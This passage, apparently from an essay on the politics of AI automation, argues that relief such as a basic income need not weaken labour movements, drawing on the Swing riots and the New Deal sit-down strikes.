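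| Slower deployment | Starts and ends later | People keep their skills and jobs for longer | Lowers it at first |

Sterri and Skjelbred's case against relief depends on the claim that people protected from hardship won't mobilise. The Swing riots give this claim some support, since threshing machines led to less unrest near manufacturing towns, where farm labourers could probably find other work.

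But people with no money can't strike for long. A basic income would work like a strike fund and could let workers at a highly automated port stay on strike until the machines began to break down. Desperate people may also give up on politics, as Sterri and Skjelbred's own idea of anticipatory helplessness suggests.

The New Deal is another reason to doubt that relief ends a movement. Free Systems lists the sit-down strikes among the pressures that produced the New Deal, but the most famous, at General Motors, began at the end of 1936, more than three years after federal relief started. Those strikers had jobs and wanted the company to recognise their union, so their example may not apply to people whom AI has replaced.

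Campaigners could therefore ask for relief and a research ban in the same bill. Governments might still pass the relief and drop the ban, as Sterri and Skjelbred fear. But unions are unlikely to join a campaign that wants their members to go without help, and the plan can't work without the unions.
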